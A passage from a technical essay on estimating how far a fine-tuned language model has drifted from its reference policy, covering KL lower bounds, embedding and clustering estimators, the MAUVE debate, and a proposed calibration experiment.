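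Some remedies reduce the noise or give up the lower bound. Song and Ermon cap eᶠ when averaging it, which lowers the variance but adds bias. Ryu and colleagues observe that estimators which learn the density ratio and average its logarithm avoid the ceiling because they don't provide a lower bound. One way to learn that ratio is to train a classifier to tell the two samples apart. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025) concludes that most later improvements to Donsker-Varadhan estimators need substantially more samples and computation.

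### When the reference policy's probabilities are available

The ceiling comes from not knowing π_ref's probabilities, so it disappears for someone who can query π_ref for them, even if they can only sample from π. This happens when a company sells access to a fine-tuned version of an open-weight model. Anyone can download the original, but the company returns only text from its own version.

Let m be any other model that assigns probabilities to the same texts. For every text,

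ln(π/π_ref) = ln(m/π_ref) + ln(π/m).

Averaging over responses from π gives

KL(π‖π_ref) = E_π[ln(m/π_ref)] + KL(π‖m).

The last term can't be negative, so

KL(π‖π_ref) ≥ E_π[ln(m/π_ref)].

The right-hand side can be estimated from samples of π without knowing π's probabilities. It falls short of the true divergence by KL(π‖m), so a better model of π gives a tighter bound. In the two-answer example, if m assigns probability 0.8 to A and 0.2 to B, the bound is 0.9 ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.2/0.5) = 0.33 nats, compared with a true divergence of 0.37. If m assigned only 0.3 to A, the bound would be −0.43, which is valid but useless because KL divergence is never negative.

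A convenient way to make m is to fine-tune a copy of π_ref on some of the responses collected from π. Before this training, m equals π_ref and the bound is zero. Afterwards, the bound equals the drop in average surprise on held-out responses.

Keeping those responses separate is essential. Suppose there has been no drift, and each response has a surprise of 139 nats under π_ref, as in the earlier example of 200 tokens, each with probability one half. A model that had memorised 5,000 training responses would give each a probability of 1/5,000, or a surprise of 8.5 nats. The formula, averaged over those same responses, would return about 130 nats, although the true divergence is zero.

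The ln N ceiling doesn't apply here because m is normalised, meaning that its probabilities sum to one. With f = ln(m/π_ref), the troublesome average in the Donsker-Varadhan bound is

E_ref[m/π_ref] = Σ π_ref(y) × m(y)/π_ref(y) = Σ m(y) = 1.

The softmax normalises a language model's probabilities, so the logarithm of the normalising term is exactly zero and doesn't have to be estimated from samples. A critic network like MINE's lacks this property.

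Reinhardt, Tkačik and ten Wolde (2025), in *ML-PWS*, use the same principle to measure how much information a signal transmits. They fit a model to the output given the input and calculate the rest from the known distribution of inputs. In one simulation, the bound was far too low with little training data but reached the true value with about 1,000 training examples. It remained valid when the model couldn't represent the correlations in the output. A competing method that fitted a second model instead of using the known distribution overestimated the true value. They also stress that the guarantee requires samples from the real system. For drift, averaging over texts generated by m would give KL(m‖π_ref), which isn't guaranteed to be a lower bound on KL(π‖π_ref).

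The bound depends on an average over all of π's responses, so estimating it from a finite sample adds some uncertainty. If the log-ratio could take extreme values, a few unseen responses might change the average a lot. McAllester and Stratos keep surprise bounded by giving every text a minimum probability. For a log-ratio, the user can replace m with a mixture of 99% m and 1% π_ref. The mixture is still normalised, its log-ratio to π_ref never falls below ln 0.01 ≈ −4.6, and the bound drops by at most 0.01 nats. To limit high values, the user can count any log-ratio above a chosen cap as equal to the cap. This can only lower the average, so the bound stays valid.

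With a cap of 100 nats, all values lie in a range 104.6 nats wide. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result for averages of bounded quantities, then gives a 99% margin of 104.6 × √(ln 100 / 2N), or 2.2 nats for 5,000 held-out responses. If the values average 50 nats, the user can certify a divergence of almost 48 nats. Without π_ref's probabilities, certifying 48 nats would require at least 7 × 10²⁰ reference responses.

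Without assumptions about the distributions, samples can't give a tight upper bound on drift. Suppose a model has stored ten billion of π_ref's responses and replays them at random. A sample of 5,000 responses from this model has only about a 0.1% chance of containing a repeat, so it looks just like a sample from π_ref. Yet if each response has a surprisal of 139 nats under π_ref, the model's divergence from π_ref is 139 − ln 10¹⁰, or about 116 nats. Any distribution-free upper bound must therefore be at least that high, even if no drift has occurred. McAllester and Stratos use a similar argument to show that N samples can't certify an entropy much above 2 ln N. A lower bound on the entropy of text would prove that no model could predict the text better than that bound.

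A user who can compute π's probabilities but can only sample from π_ref can certify a large KL(π_ref‖π) by swapping the two policies in the fitted-model bound. Access to π's probabilities does not help in the same way with KL(π‖π_ref). The user could fit a model m_ref to the reference responses and average ln(π/m_ref) over π's responses, but this would overstate the drift if m_ref gave those responses too little probability, as it probably would because its training data contained few texts like them.

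If π's probabilities are unavailable too, the ceiling can't be any higher. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (Ozair, Lynch and colleagues, 2019) states the same limit for samples from both distributions. The table summarises the four cases, where N is the number of samples from π_ref. The guarantees make no assumptions about the distributions beyond those listed in the table.

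| Access | Guaranteed minimum for KL(π‖π_ref) | Guaranteed maximum | Estimate without a guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of both, samples from π | Approaches the true value as the sample grows, if the log-ratio is bounded | Also approaches the true value, if the log-ratio is bounded | Average log-ratio, which is unbiased |
| Probabilities of π_ref, samples from π | E_π[ln(m/π_ref)] minus a sampling margin, with no ln N ceiling | Too high to be useful for long, varied responses | Cross-entropy minus an estimate of π's entropy |
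| Probabilities of π, samples from π_ref | At most ln N | None that is finite | Average of ln(π/m_ref) over responses from π |
| Samples from both | At most ln N | None that is finite | Nearest neighbours, neural estimators, or a model fitted to each policy |

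## From strings to vectors: what embedding does to the divergence

A nearest-neighbour estimator needs points drawn from a density, and text provides neither. An encoder can supply the points by mapping each text to a vector. The estimator then estimates the embedding-level divergence, which is the KL divergence between the two policies' distributions of vectors. This can be far smaller than the divergence between their distributions of text, and the estimate responds to different kinds of change.

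### Giving text a distance and a density

Strings have no natural distance. Edit distance counts the fewest single-character changes that turn one string into another. By that measure, "the drug is safe" is two changes away from "the drug is unsafe" and much further from "this medicine poses no danger". Developers instead train encoders to place texts with similar meanings close together.

Embedded strings still have no density. There are only countably many finite strings, so an encoder can produce only countably many vectors, and each vector it does produce has positive probability. This is why repeated answers can make the estimate infinite. More data makes this worse because more answers repeat, and a larger k helps only until the sample contains more than k copies of the same answer.

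Besides adding noise to restore a density, Pillutla and colleagues use principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps only the directions in which the pooled vectors vary most. They found that the nearest-neighbour estimator needed PCA to reduce the vectors from 1,024 coordinates to fewer than 50. With more than 100, the estimates could violate the basic rule that a distribution's divergence from a blend of itself and another distribution must not rise as its own share of the blend grows.

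The noise level is hard to choose. In the two-answer example, where fine-tuning moved a 50/50 split to 90/10, noise with a standard deviation equal to the distance between the two answers' vectors would lower the true divergence from 0.37 to 0.07 nats. Much weaker noise preserves nearly all of the divergence but can still dominate the distances between texts. If the vectors have 1,024 coordinates and two texts lie 0.1 apart, noise of 0.01 per coordinate puts them about 0.46 apart and two copies of the same text about 0.45 apart. It therefore makes sense to project first and add noise only to the remaining coordinates.

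### The data processing inequality

The encoder, the projection and the noise work the same way whichever policy wrote the text, so by the data processing inequality none of them can increase the KL divergence.

The proof uses the chain rule. Let y be a text and z the vector that a step produces from it. Because z depends on y in the same way under both policies, its probability given y cancels from the log-ratio:

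log[π(y, z)/π_ref(y, z)] = log[π(y)/π_ref(y)]

The pair therefore has the same divergence as the text alone. The chain rule also splits the pair's divergence in the other order, which gives

KL(texts) = KL(vectors) + average over vectors from π of KL(texts given the vector).

The last term cannot be negative, so the divergence between vectors is at most the divergence between texts. The same argument applies to each later step, with the previous step's output in place of y.

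The last term is zero if each vector could have come from only one text. Pillutla and colleagues point out that a one-to-one encoder therefore preserves the whole divergence. Real encoders may not be one-to-one. An encoder that uses only the first 512 tokens gives the same vector to any two responses that differ only after that point. One that averages the vectors of individual words ignores their order, so it would not detect drift that changed only word order.

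### Why a one-to-one encoder is not enough

The equality holds between true divergences, which depend on the probability of each exact text. We can learn almost nothing about these probabilities from a finite sample of long responses, because hardly any response occurs twice. The estimator relies on the assumption that texts with nearby embeddings have similar log-ratios, and a one-to-one embedding does nothing to ensure this.

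An extreme example is an encoder that gives every possible string its own random vector from a standard Gaussian. This encoder is one-to-one, so the embedding-level divergence equals the sequence KL. But if no response repeats, both samples look like draws from the same Gaussian, and the nearest-neighbour estimate will be close to zero, apart from noise, even if the sequence KL is 100 nats.

A good encoder helps, but the estimator still can't detect differences finer than the spacing between sampled points. In practice, it measures something closer to the divergence between blurred versions of the two embedding distributions than to the divergence between the original distributions over strings.

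### What clustering discards

Some methods avoid densities by sorting the embedded texts into groups and comparing how often each policy's responses fall into each group. A common choice is k-means clustering, which assigns each vector to the nearest of a set number of centres. Pimentel, Meister and Cotterell (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation*, show exactly what this leaves out:

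KL(π‖π_ref) = KL(clusters) + Σ π(c) KL(texts within cluster c)

This is the data processing identity with the cluster c in place of the vector. Suppose the reference policy answers "Yes." with probability 0.25, "Certainly!" with 0.25 and "No." with 0.5, and fine-tuning changes these to 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. The sequence KL is 0.68 nats. If the two positive answers share a cluster, the between-cluster part is again 0.37 nats. Clustering discards the other 0.31, which comes from the change in wording.

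The discarded part would be zero if all the texts in each cluster had the same log-ratio. Pillutla and colleagues group texts by log-ratio to prove that, for divergences with a finite maximum, some set of 2k clusters leaves an error of at most a constant divided by k. The result does not cover KL, which has no maximum. Forming those clusters would also require already knowing the log-ratios, and k-means groups texts by their embeddings instead.

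Pimentel and colleagues also checked how well probabilities estimated from 500 clusters matched those that four GPT-2 models gave to their own texts. The correlation was negative for all four models. Probabilities from a simple model that predicts each word from the previous four, fitted to equally small samples, correlated strongly with the GPT-2 probabilities.

### Why the estimate is not a lower bound

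The data processing inequality implies that the divergence between the embedding distributions is never larger than the drift itself. An estimate of that divergence can still exceed the drift, because the estimate can be too high or too low. For the 1,024-dimensional Gaussian clouds discussed earlier, the nearest-neighbour estimate was several times too high for one change and negative for another.

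Clustering also causes errors in both directions. Using few clusters lowers the true divergence between the clustered distributions, while small samples tend to raise the estimate because chance differences between the two sets of counts look like drift. If two samples of 5,000 responses come from the same policy and fall into 500 clusters of similar size, the estimate will average about 0.1 nats instead of zero.

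A guaranteed lower bound requires clusters chosen without looking at the responses being counted, and a margin for sampling error. The earlier test for a fixed phrase works this way with two clusters, and the ln N ceiling applies to it.

### Three changes to a policy

Three changes to a policy show how differently sequence KL and embeddings can rank drift.

| Change | KL(π‖π_ref), nats | Effect on the embeddings | Likely estimate from 1,000 responses each |
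|---|---|---|---|
| Every response now opens with a phrase that the reference used once in 1,000 responses | 6.9 | Every vector moves slightly | Close to zero |
| The mix of two topics goes from 50/50 to 90/10 | 0.37 | 40% of responses move to a distant region | About 0.37 with a suitable estimator |
| A harmful answer that the reference gave once in 1,000 responses never appears | 0.001 | One vector in 1,000 moves | Indistinguishable from zero |

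In the first case, each response is 1,000 times as likely under π as under π_ref, so the divergence is ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats. A few opening words barely change the meaning of a long answer, so suppose they shift every vector in the same direction by 5% of the typical distance between two responses. For a Gaussian cloud in 20 dimensions, that shift gives a divergence of only 0.05 nats. PCA might remove even that, because the shift adds only about 0.1% to the total variance of the pooled sample. A one-to-one encoder would preserve the full 6.9 nats in principle, but the evidence would be the roughly one in 1,000 reference responses that contain the phrase, and the phrase would move their vectors only slightly.

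An experiment by Pimentel and colleagues suggests that embeddings miss changes like this. They took 5,000 human-written web texts, altered half of them, and compared the altered and unaltered texts using 500 clusters. Removing every "a", "an" and "the" barely affected the cluster-based divergences, although it would hugely change the string probabilities. Cutting the texts to a third of their length had a larger effect. Shuffling words, removing function words, and swapping the first halves of texts with those of other texts all changed the divergences noticeably.

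Embeddings suit the second case, in which the topics form two separate clumps and the distribution of responses within each topic stays the same. With equal sample sizes, π contributes 9 in 14 of the points in the first clump and 1 in 6 in the second. The neighbour-counting estimator converts these shares into density ratios of 1.8 and 0.2, which give a divergence of 0.37 nats. This works in any number of dimensions because both policies' points have the same distribution within each clump. Grouping the points into two clusters and counting each policy's share would work equally well.

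The third change might matter most to the people responsible for the model's safety, yet its divergence is only −ln 0.999, or 0.001 nats. This is a limitation of the KL divergence itself, so perfect access to both models' probabilities would not change the figure. The divergence would also be small for the opposite change, at 0.013 nats if a harmful answer went from once in a billion responses to once in 1,000. Sampling makes the third change harder still to measure, because 1,000 reference responses would not include the harmful answer 37% of the time.

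### Low intrinsic dimension

The best defence of nearest-neighbour estimates for text is that embeddings may have a low intrinsic dimension. If vectors with 1,024 coordinates lie on a surface with only s dimensions, s replaces d in the bias bound from Singh and Póczos.

Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025), in *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, measured s for 10,000 texts from English Wikipedia. They used the TwoNN estimator, which divides each point's distance to its second-nearest neighbour by its distance to the nearest. On an s-dimensional surface, this ratio exceeds 2 with probability 2⁻ˢ, which is half the time on a line and about once in a million points in 20 dimensions. The estimates of s ranged from 11 to 81, although most of the encoders produced vectors with 1,024 to 4,096 coordinates.

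These values may be too low, because TwoNN also assumes a nearly constant density around each point. By a rough calculation, TwoNN would return only about 200 for 10,000 points from a Gaussian that varies in 1,024 directions. The measured values are still well below 200, so text embeddings seem to vary in far fewer directions than they have coordinates.

Responses to a single prompt may vary even less. In *Understanding Private Evolution as Learning-Augmented Clustering*, McMillan, Talwar and Zhou (2026) had language models write 3,000 variations of one medical text and embedded them in 768 dimensions. Over a range of temperatures, 80% of the variance lay in 10 to 21 principal directions for a Mistral model and 4 to 32 for a Llama model. This measure ignores the remaining 20%, which is more than enough to contain the effect of a fixed opening phrase.

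A lower figure that often appears in this literature is the dimension of the cloud formed by the token vectors inside a single text. *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Robust Detection of AI-Generated Texts* (2023) estimates this dimension. *Counter Turing Test (CT^2)* (2024) cites a value of about 9 for most European languages and reports 6 to 7 for Hindi. These figures do not measure how many directions a policy's responses vary in.

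Even if a low estimate of the intrinsic dimension s is correct, s may still be too high for these estimators to work well. If Zhao and Lai's rate for Gaussian tails holds with s in place of d, cutting the bias tenfold takes about 3 million times as much data when s is 11 and 10¹¹ times as much when s is 20. When s is 81, increasing the sample size from 1,000 to a million would still leave 85% of the bias. McMillan and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for a different measure of distance between distributions, describing the rate as relatively slow when the intrinsic dimension is moderately large.

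This defence also requires using s as the factor d in the two-sample formula. If s is 20, entering 1,024 makes the estimate 51 times too large, so the change in topic mix would appear as 19 nats instead of 0.37. The entropy estimator also needs the volume of an s-dimensional ball. *Nearest-Neighbor Radii under Dependent Sampling* (2026) makes this correction for simulated data with s underlying dimensions and 20 coordinates. After projection to s principal components, the entropy estimates approached the true value as the sample grew. The simulation used a flat surface of known dimension, whereas for text s must be estimated, and any percentage error in s produces the same percentage error in the divergence estimate.

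The two policies may not share the same s, either. McMillan and colleagues found that the dimension rises with temperature, so a fine-tuned policy with less varied responses could have a smaller s than its reference. The ball volumes would then no longer cancel, and no value of d would make the two-sample formula correct. Counting neighbours avoids choosing a dimension, but the density ratio it is meant to estimate would not exist.

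### The choice of encoder

The estimate also depends on which encoder produced the vectors and on the instructions given to it. Tsukagoshi and Sasano tested encoders that accept a description of the task along with the text. One encoder's embeddings of the same Wikipedia texts had an intrinsic dimension of 16 with instructions for clustering and 81 with instructions for search queries. Search depends on finer differences between texts than clustering does.

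Larger encoders may separate texts more clearly. *Foundation Model's Embedded Representations May Detect Distribution Shift* (2023) compares two parts of a collection of tweets, one labelled automatically and the other by hand. The texts look similar on the surface, but for five of six models, the embeddings of the two parts formed clearly separate groups in the first two principal components. The separation grew with model size, though the models also differed in design and training data.

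*Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) argues for using the language model's own internal vectors, because a separate encoder may represent text differently from the model. People who have only samples can't obtain these vectors. Measuring drift also requires putting both samples through the same encoder. If each policy embedded its own responses, identical texts would get different vectors, and the data processing inequality would no longer apply.

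Distances between embeddings have no natural unit, so they need a reference for comparison. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) measures how web text collected for training changed over the years and compares the shift in its average embedding with the distances between different collections. Within one collection, the average embedding moved as far as the distance between two separate collections, while the average distance to the tenth-nearest neighbour changed by less than a tenth as much. A nearest-neighbour entropy estimate depends only on distances within a sample, so it could largely miss such a shift. A two-sample estimate also uses the distances between samples.

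### Responses to many prompts

Pooling the responses to all the prompts, instead of averaging the divergences for each prompt, can lower the divergence further because it discards which prompt each response answered. Suppose the reference policy answers "yes" to one prompt 90% of the time and to another 10% of the time, and fine-tuning swaps these rates. The divergence is 1.76 nats for each prompt, but the pooled answers are half "yes" and half "no" under both policies, so their divergence is zero.

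Embedding each prompt together with its response keeps the link between them, but it can cause a different error when both policies answer the same prompts, because the two-sample formula assumes independent samples. Suppose each policy answers the same 1,000 prompts once. The nearest reference point to a response from π will often be the reference policy's answer to the same prompt, while π's sample contains no other answer to that prompt. If the nearest reference point is typically half as far away as the nearest other point in π's sample, the estimate in 20 dimensions is 20 × ln 0.5, or about −14 nats, even if the policies are identical.

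Drawing a separate random set of prompts for each policy restores independence. But a response's nearest neighbours are then mostly answers to other prompts, so the estimate mainly reflects broad changes in topic and style. The alternative is to collect many responses to each prompt, compute a divergence for each prompt and average the results. With 500 prompts and 1,000 responses to each, this takes 500,000 responses from each policy. Averaging over prompts reduces the noise, but the bias is still that of an estimate from 1,000 points.

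## What experiments on generated text show

Experiments on generated text show that embedding-based estimates can rank language models by quality, but not that the estimates are accurate in nats. The closest test of nearest-neighbour and kernel estimators is Pillutla and colleagues' study of MAUVE, a score for how closely a model's text resembles human writing.

### The MAUVE score

Let P be the distribution of human text and Q the distribution of a model's text. KL(P‖Q) can be infinite, so MAUVE compares both with a blend of the two:

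R = λP + (1 − λ)Q

Because P makes up a share λ of the blend R and Q the rest, KL(P‖R) can't exceed −ln λ and KL(Q‖R) can't exceed −ln(1 − λ). As λ increases from 0 to 1, the first divergence falls and the second rises. MAUVE plots exp(−c KL(P‖R)) against exp(−c KL(Q‖R)) for many values of λ, and the score is the area under the curve. The constant c, usually 5, only changes the scale. Identical distributions score 1, and with c = 5, two distributions with no text in common score about 0.004.

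The bounds on the two divergences keep the score finite, but they also obscure large differences. For the earlier policy that opens every response with a fixed phrase, the KL divergence is 6.9 nats if the reference policy used the phrase once in 1,000 responses and 20.7 nats if it used it once in a billion. The policy's divergence from an equal mixture of the two policies is 0.692 nats in the first case and 0.693 in the second, so even an exact MAUVE score would barely distinguish them.

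### Five estimators on GPT-2 text

Pillutla and colleagues gave GPT-2 models of four sizes the first 35 tokens of each of 5,000 web articles. The models continued each article for up to 1,024 tokens, about 750 words, and the researchers compared the results with the human originals. For each size, some runs sampled from the model's full next-token distribution ("plain sampling" below), and others used nucleus (top-p) sampling. An encoder turned each text into a vector with 1,024 coordinates.

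They then estimated the divergences from the blends in five ways. The default was clustering, with 500 clusters. The others were a classifier trained to tell the two samples apart, neighbour counting, kernel density estimation, and a Gaussian fitted to each sample. The last three needed the PCA step described earlier. Five or ten components were enough to reproduce the expected effects of model size, sampling method and text length.

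To produce a human ranking, 214 crowd workers compared continuations from all eight combinations of the four model sizes and two sampling methods, judging which text was more human-like, interesting and sensible. Spearman rank correlation measures the agreement between two rankings, and is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated orders and −1 for opposite orders. Every estimation method had a correlation of 0.95 to 1.0 with the clustering method. At its best settings, each also had a correlation of at least 0.857 with the human ranking for human-likeness.

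The 0.857 is a cautious figure, since it is the lowest correlation obtainable after moving each setting's score up or down by one standard deviation. The average scores from the clustering method give about 0.95. However, the test is fairly easy, because someone could also get 0.857 without reading any of the text, by ranking all the nucleus settings above all the plain ones and sorting each group by model size.

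The results also depend on the settings. The Gaussian fit became much worse with 100 components, and the nearest-neighbour method could not separate two nucleus sampling settings that the clustering method ranked. Pillutla and colleagues could check each choice against the human ranking or the default score, but someone measuring drift in a closed model has no such ranking to tune against. This is one reason to prefer clustering, which Pillutla and colleagues recommend because it is less sensitive to its settings.

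The methods agreed more on how the models ranked than on the size of the divergences. Pillutla and colleagues set the scaling constant c to 10 for the neighbour and kernel methods, 5 for clustering, 2.5 for the classifier and 1 for the Gaussian fit. The choice of c doesn't affect the order of the models, but the different values suggest that the raw divergences differed severalfold between methods. The experiment also estimated only divergences from blends of the two distributions, which are easier to estimate than KL(π‖π_ref) because the density ratio has a fixed upper limit.

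### Why does the score match human judgement?

Pimentel and colleagues tested whether MAUVE's success came from its unusual divergence or from its clustering. They drew 5,000 continuations from each of eight GPT-2 settings, again four sizes with two sampling methods, using the first ten words of human web texts as prompts. They repeated the procedure with five random seeds.

One study compared five measures: KL divergence in each direction, an exponential of one of them, the area used by MAUVE, and the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which averages each distribution's KL divergence from an even mixture of the two. Each measure was computed both from 500 clusters of embeddings and from 5-gram models, which predict each word from the previous four. All five predicted human judgement better and varied less between seeds when computed from clusters. Two older measures, KL(Q‖P) and the Jensen-Shannon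 divergence, did slightly better than MAUVE's area.

Yet the clusters were a poor approximation of the text distributions. They discard all the divergence within each cluster, and, as mentioned earlier, their probabilities correlated negatively with GPT-2's own, unlike those from the 5-gram models. Some of the 5-gram models' success may reflect text length, because almost any model gives a long text a lower probability than a short one. Still, the negative correlation makes it doubtful that clusters can recover a string divergence. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that MAUVE was "right for the wrong reasons" and that it worked because of the clustering.

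They also showed that the score could be gamed. On all the cluster-based measures, human text with every "a", "an" and "the" removed scored as closer to ordinary human text than GPT-2 XL's output did.

In reply, Pillutla and colleagues accept that 5-gram estimates predict human judgement less well, but they reject clustering as the main cause because neighbour counting, kernels, the classifier and the Gaussian fit did nearly as well without it. They credit the embeddings instead, and support this by computing MAUVE from different representations of the text. The table gives the cautious version of each correlation with the human rankings.

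| Representation of the text | Human-like | Interesting | Sensible |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 embeddings | 0.857 | 0.714 | 0.762 |
| Average of GloVe word vectors | 0.928 | 0.738 | 0.833 |
| N-gram kernel | 0.500 | 0.262 | 0.429 |
| Subsequence kernel | 0.286 | 0.214 | 0.214 |

GloVe gives each word one fixed vector, whatever the context. Averaging these vectors discards word order, but the averages still predicted human judgement slightly better than GPT-2's embeddings did. The two kernels, which compare strings directly without learned vectors, did much worse. This is good evidence that learned representations matter more than the method of estimating the divergence. It doesn't address the other criticism, that the estimate is far from the divergence between strings.

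### Ranking by quality and measuring a divergence

In another experiment, Pillutla and colleagues computed MAUVE from the models' own probabilities. Nobody knows the probability of a human text, so they used GPT-2 XL's probabilities in place of the human ones. The score correlated at only 0.371 with the human ranking, and it put plain sampling above nucleus sampling, whereas people preferred nucleus sampling. Without ties, a rank correlation of 0.371 is possible with six settings but not with eight, so the figure probably leaves out the two XL settings.

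Pillutla and colleagues count this order as a failure, and it is one for a measure of quality. Although GPT-2 XL is a rough substitute for human writers, the order may well be correct as a ranking by divergence. Nucleus sampling with p = 0.9 only produces tokens from the smallest set of most likely tokens that together hold at least 90% of the probability. If one token in ten of human text falls outside that set, a human text of 1,000 tokens has a chance of about 10⁻⁴⁶ of containing only permitted tokens. KL(P‖Q) is therefore infinite for nucleus sampling and finite for plain sampling. Pimentel and colleagues also note that such scores are infinite, and suggest that this may be too harsh for a model that otherwise writes well.

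The same change shows that a large move away from the reference policy can bring text closer to human writing. Suppose the reference policy is GPT-2 medium with plain sampling, and π is the same model with nucleus sampling at p = 0.9. Rescaling raises the probability of each permitted token by a factor of up to 1/0.9, so KL(π‖π_ref) can reach 0.105 nats per token, or 105 nats over 1,000 tokens. The MAUVE score rises from 0.446 to 0.936, and people find the text much more human-like.

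The dispute is therefore about which part of the method produces a good ranking, and neither side's experiments test whether an estimate is accurate in nats. Removing details that readers don't care about, such as the exact wording, may even improve a ranking by helping the estimate predict their judgement, but KL divergence counts those details in full.

Probabilities are sometimes useful for ranking models. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) cites a finding that, for models that generate synthetic training data, ranking candidates by how well they predict real test text agrees with later performance about as well as ranking them by MAUVE.

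### Tests since 2025

In *SOL*, Kornhardt, Piening and colleagues (2026) generated new samples from the same eight GPT-2 settings and computed MAUVE with newer encoders. The correlation with the human-likeness ranking was 0.857 with GPT-2 Large and 0.881 with both OLMo2 1B and Dream 7B, which is the smallest improvement possible with eight settings and no ties. Their own measure, SOL, compares the vectors of all the tokens in each text and reached 0.952 with Dream. It is a transport distance, based on how far the points of one sample must move to match the other, so it isn't measured in nats.

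Pillutla and colleagues, Pimentel and colleagues, and Kornhardt and colleagues all rely on the same human judgements of text from GPT-2, a model family released in 2019, so the later results don't independently confirm the earlier ones. A measure can match those judgements well and still do badly on current chat models, whose text seldom has GPT-2's obvious faults.

Kornhardt and colleagues also reproduced the finding that replacing tokens near the beginning of a text with random ones hardly affects the MAUVE score in its usual setup, which represents each text by the vector at its last token. A policy that had learned a new opening could therefore look unchanged. Averaging the vectors of all the tokens helped, but the score was then already near zero when a tenth of the text was corrupted, so it couldn't distinguish moderate damage from severe damage.

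MAUVE scores also depend on sample size. With the usual choice of one cluster for every ten samples, Kornhardt and colleagues found that the score for one model was still changing at 5,000 samples. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026) reports that every generator tested scored higher with 128 samples than with 1,024. On one dataset, the gap between the best and worst scores was 0.36 with the smaller sample and 0.62 with the larger. The rankings also changed, with one model falling from fourth place to eighth as the sample grew.

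The choice of encoder can also inflate a model's score. *ACTG-ARL* (2025) scored a single synthetic dataset with several encoders and found that the weaker ones gave higher MAUVE scores. The encoders common in earlier work process only the first 75 to 256 tokens by default, so the scores covered only the beginning of longer texts. Rankings may depend less on the encoder. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), three encoders ranked 703 pairs of models similarly by semantic distance, with rank correlations of 0.85 to 0.92. This agreement could also arise if all three encoders miss the same changes.

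*Is Your Diffusion Sampler Actually Correct?* (2026) checks directly whether samplers make the right transitions. It treats MAUVE as a secondary diagnostic because MAUVE can improve while large errors in the distribution remain, a warning that applies to all these scores.

Oyama, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) come closest to a comparison with known KL in *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors*. They used 10,000 prompts and eight instruction-tuned models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Phi and Mistral families, all released in 2024, and estimated the KL divergence between each pair of models with the half-variance formula that Kishino and colleagues used. The estimates had a rank correlation of 0.94 with a direct average of log-ratios, and 0.83 in a second test with 24 models and 1,000 prompts.

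They then collected ten responses from each model to every prompt, embedded them in 384 dimensions, and compared the KL estimates with a semantic distance, defined as one minus the average cosine similarity between the two models' responses. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. Pairs with a larger KL divergence tended to have a larger semantic distance. This is encouraging, but far from a calibration. The semantic distance isn't in nats, and it is above zero even when a model is compared with itself, unless all its responses to a prompt have the same embedding. Two models with varied responses can therefore have a larger semantic distance than two with repetitive responses.

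The KL figures in that study may also be slightly inaccurate. Oyama and colleagues sampled with top-p and top-k filters, which discard unlikely tokens. If the log-probabilities came from the unfiltered models, as the formulas suggest, the direct averages have the mismatch described earlier. Most of the pairs were separate models, whereas drift concerns one model before and after training.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare an embedding-based estimate in nats with a known KL divergence on current language models. So the accuracy of nearest-neighbour estimates for real drift is untested, and there are theoretical reasons to expect large errors.

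### An experiment that would settle it

A researcher could run the missing test with open models, because anyone with the weights can measure the true divergence. They would first fine-tune a model and save checkpoints at sequence KLs of roughly 0.5, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 nats from the reference policy, using the token-by-token estimator from Amini and colleagues to measure these values precisely. A second, independent sample from the reference policy should serve as a control, since its true divergence is zero. All sampling should be unfiltered, so that the responses follow the model's probabilities.

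The range needs to extend that far because ordinary fine-tuning can move a model far from its starting point. Kishino and colleagues estimated the entropy of their test passages at about 0.71 bits per byte, and the median divergence between models before and after fine-tuning was more than half that.

The experiment should include policies other than checkpoints from one training run, because those checkpoints probably all drift in a similar way. In the earlier Gaussian examples, similar true divergences gave very different estimates depending on whether the cloud moved or narrowed. The added policies should have true divergences of 5 and 10 nats. They could include variants whose probabilities are easy to compute, such as the reference policy at a lower temperature or with a forced opening phrase. If three policies that are all 10 nats from the reference give estimates of 1, 8 and 40 nats,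 no correction factor can make the estimator accurate for all three.

Ten prompts with 10,000 responses each would allow estimates for single prompts, without the problems of pooling. The researcher could split each set into ten separate samples of 1,000 or a hundred samples of 100. The average error at each size would show the bias, and the spread between samples would show the noise. With twelve policies and responses of 200 tokens, the experiment would require 240 million tokens. A small model on one modern GPU can realistically generate 10,000 tokens a second, so generating them would take less than seven hours.

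The researcher should run each set of responses through at least three encoders that read the whole text, and try projections to between 5 and 50 dimensions and several values of k. The researcher should choose the best combination on one family of models, then test it unchanged on another. Otherwise the result would share the weakness of the MAUVE comparison, where the best settings were known only in hindsight. The researcher should also test clustering and a classifier on the same samples, since they might do better than the nearest-neighbour estimators.

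The results should give the error in nats separately from the rank correlation. If the estimates approach the known values as the samples grow, for every kind of drift, outsiders could use them as measurements. If they are too low by a similar factor each time, a calibration curve might correct them. If they only rank the checkpoints of a single run correctly, they could still help someone follow that run, but not compare two companies' models. Above 9.2 nats, 10,000 reference responses to a prompt can't guarantee an accurate estimate, so success there would depend on regularities in how models drift and might not carry over to a new kind of training.

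A quicker check would test the assumption that responses with similar embeddings have similar log-ratios. With both models available, a researcher can compute each response's true log-ratio and see how well its nearest neighbours' log-ratios predict it. If they predict it poorly, the embedding has lost most of the information about drift, and a larger sample or a different k won't recover it.

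## Detecting a change from samples without measuring its size

Many users of a closed model only need to know whether it has changed, which is much easier to determine from samples than the size of the change in nats. In the earlier example, the fine-tuned policy opens every response with a phrase that the reference policy used once in 1,000 responses. In ten responses from each policy, the phrase will almost always appear ten times in the fine-tuned sample and never in the reference sample. If the policies were identical and ten of the twenty responses contained the phrase, the chance that all ten would be in the fine-tuned sample is 1 in 184,756. But those twenty responses can't distinguish this divergence of 6.9 nats from the 20.7 nats that would result if the reference policy used the phrase once in a billion responses.

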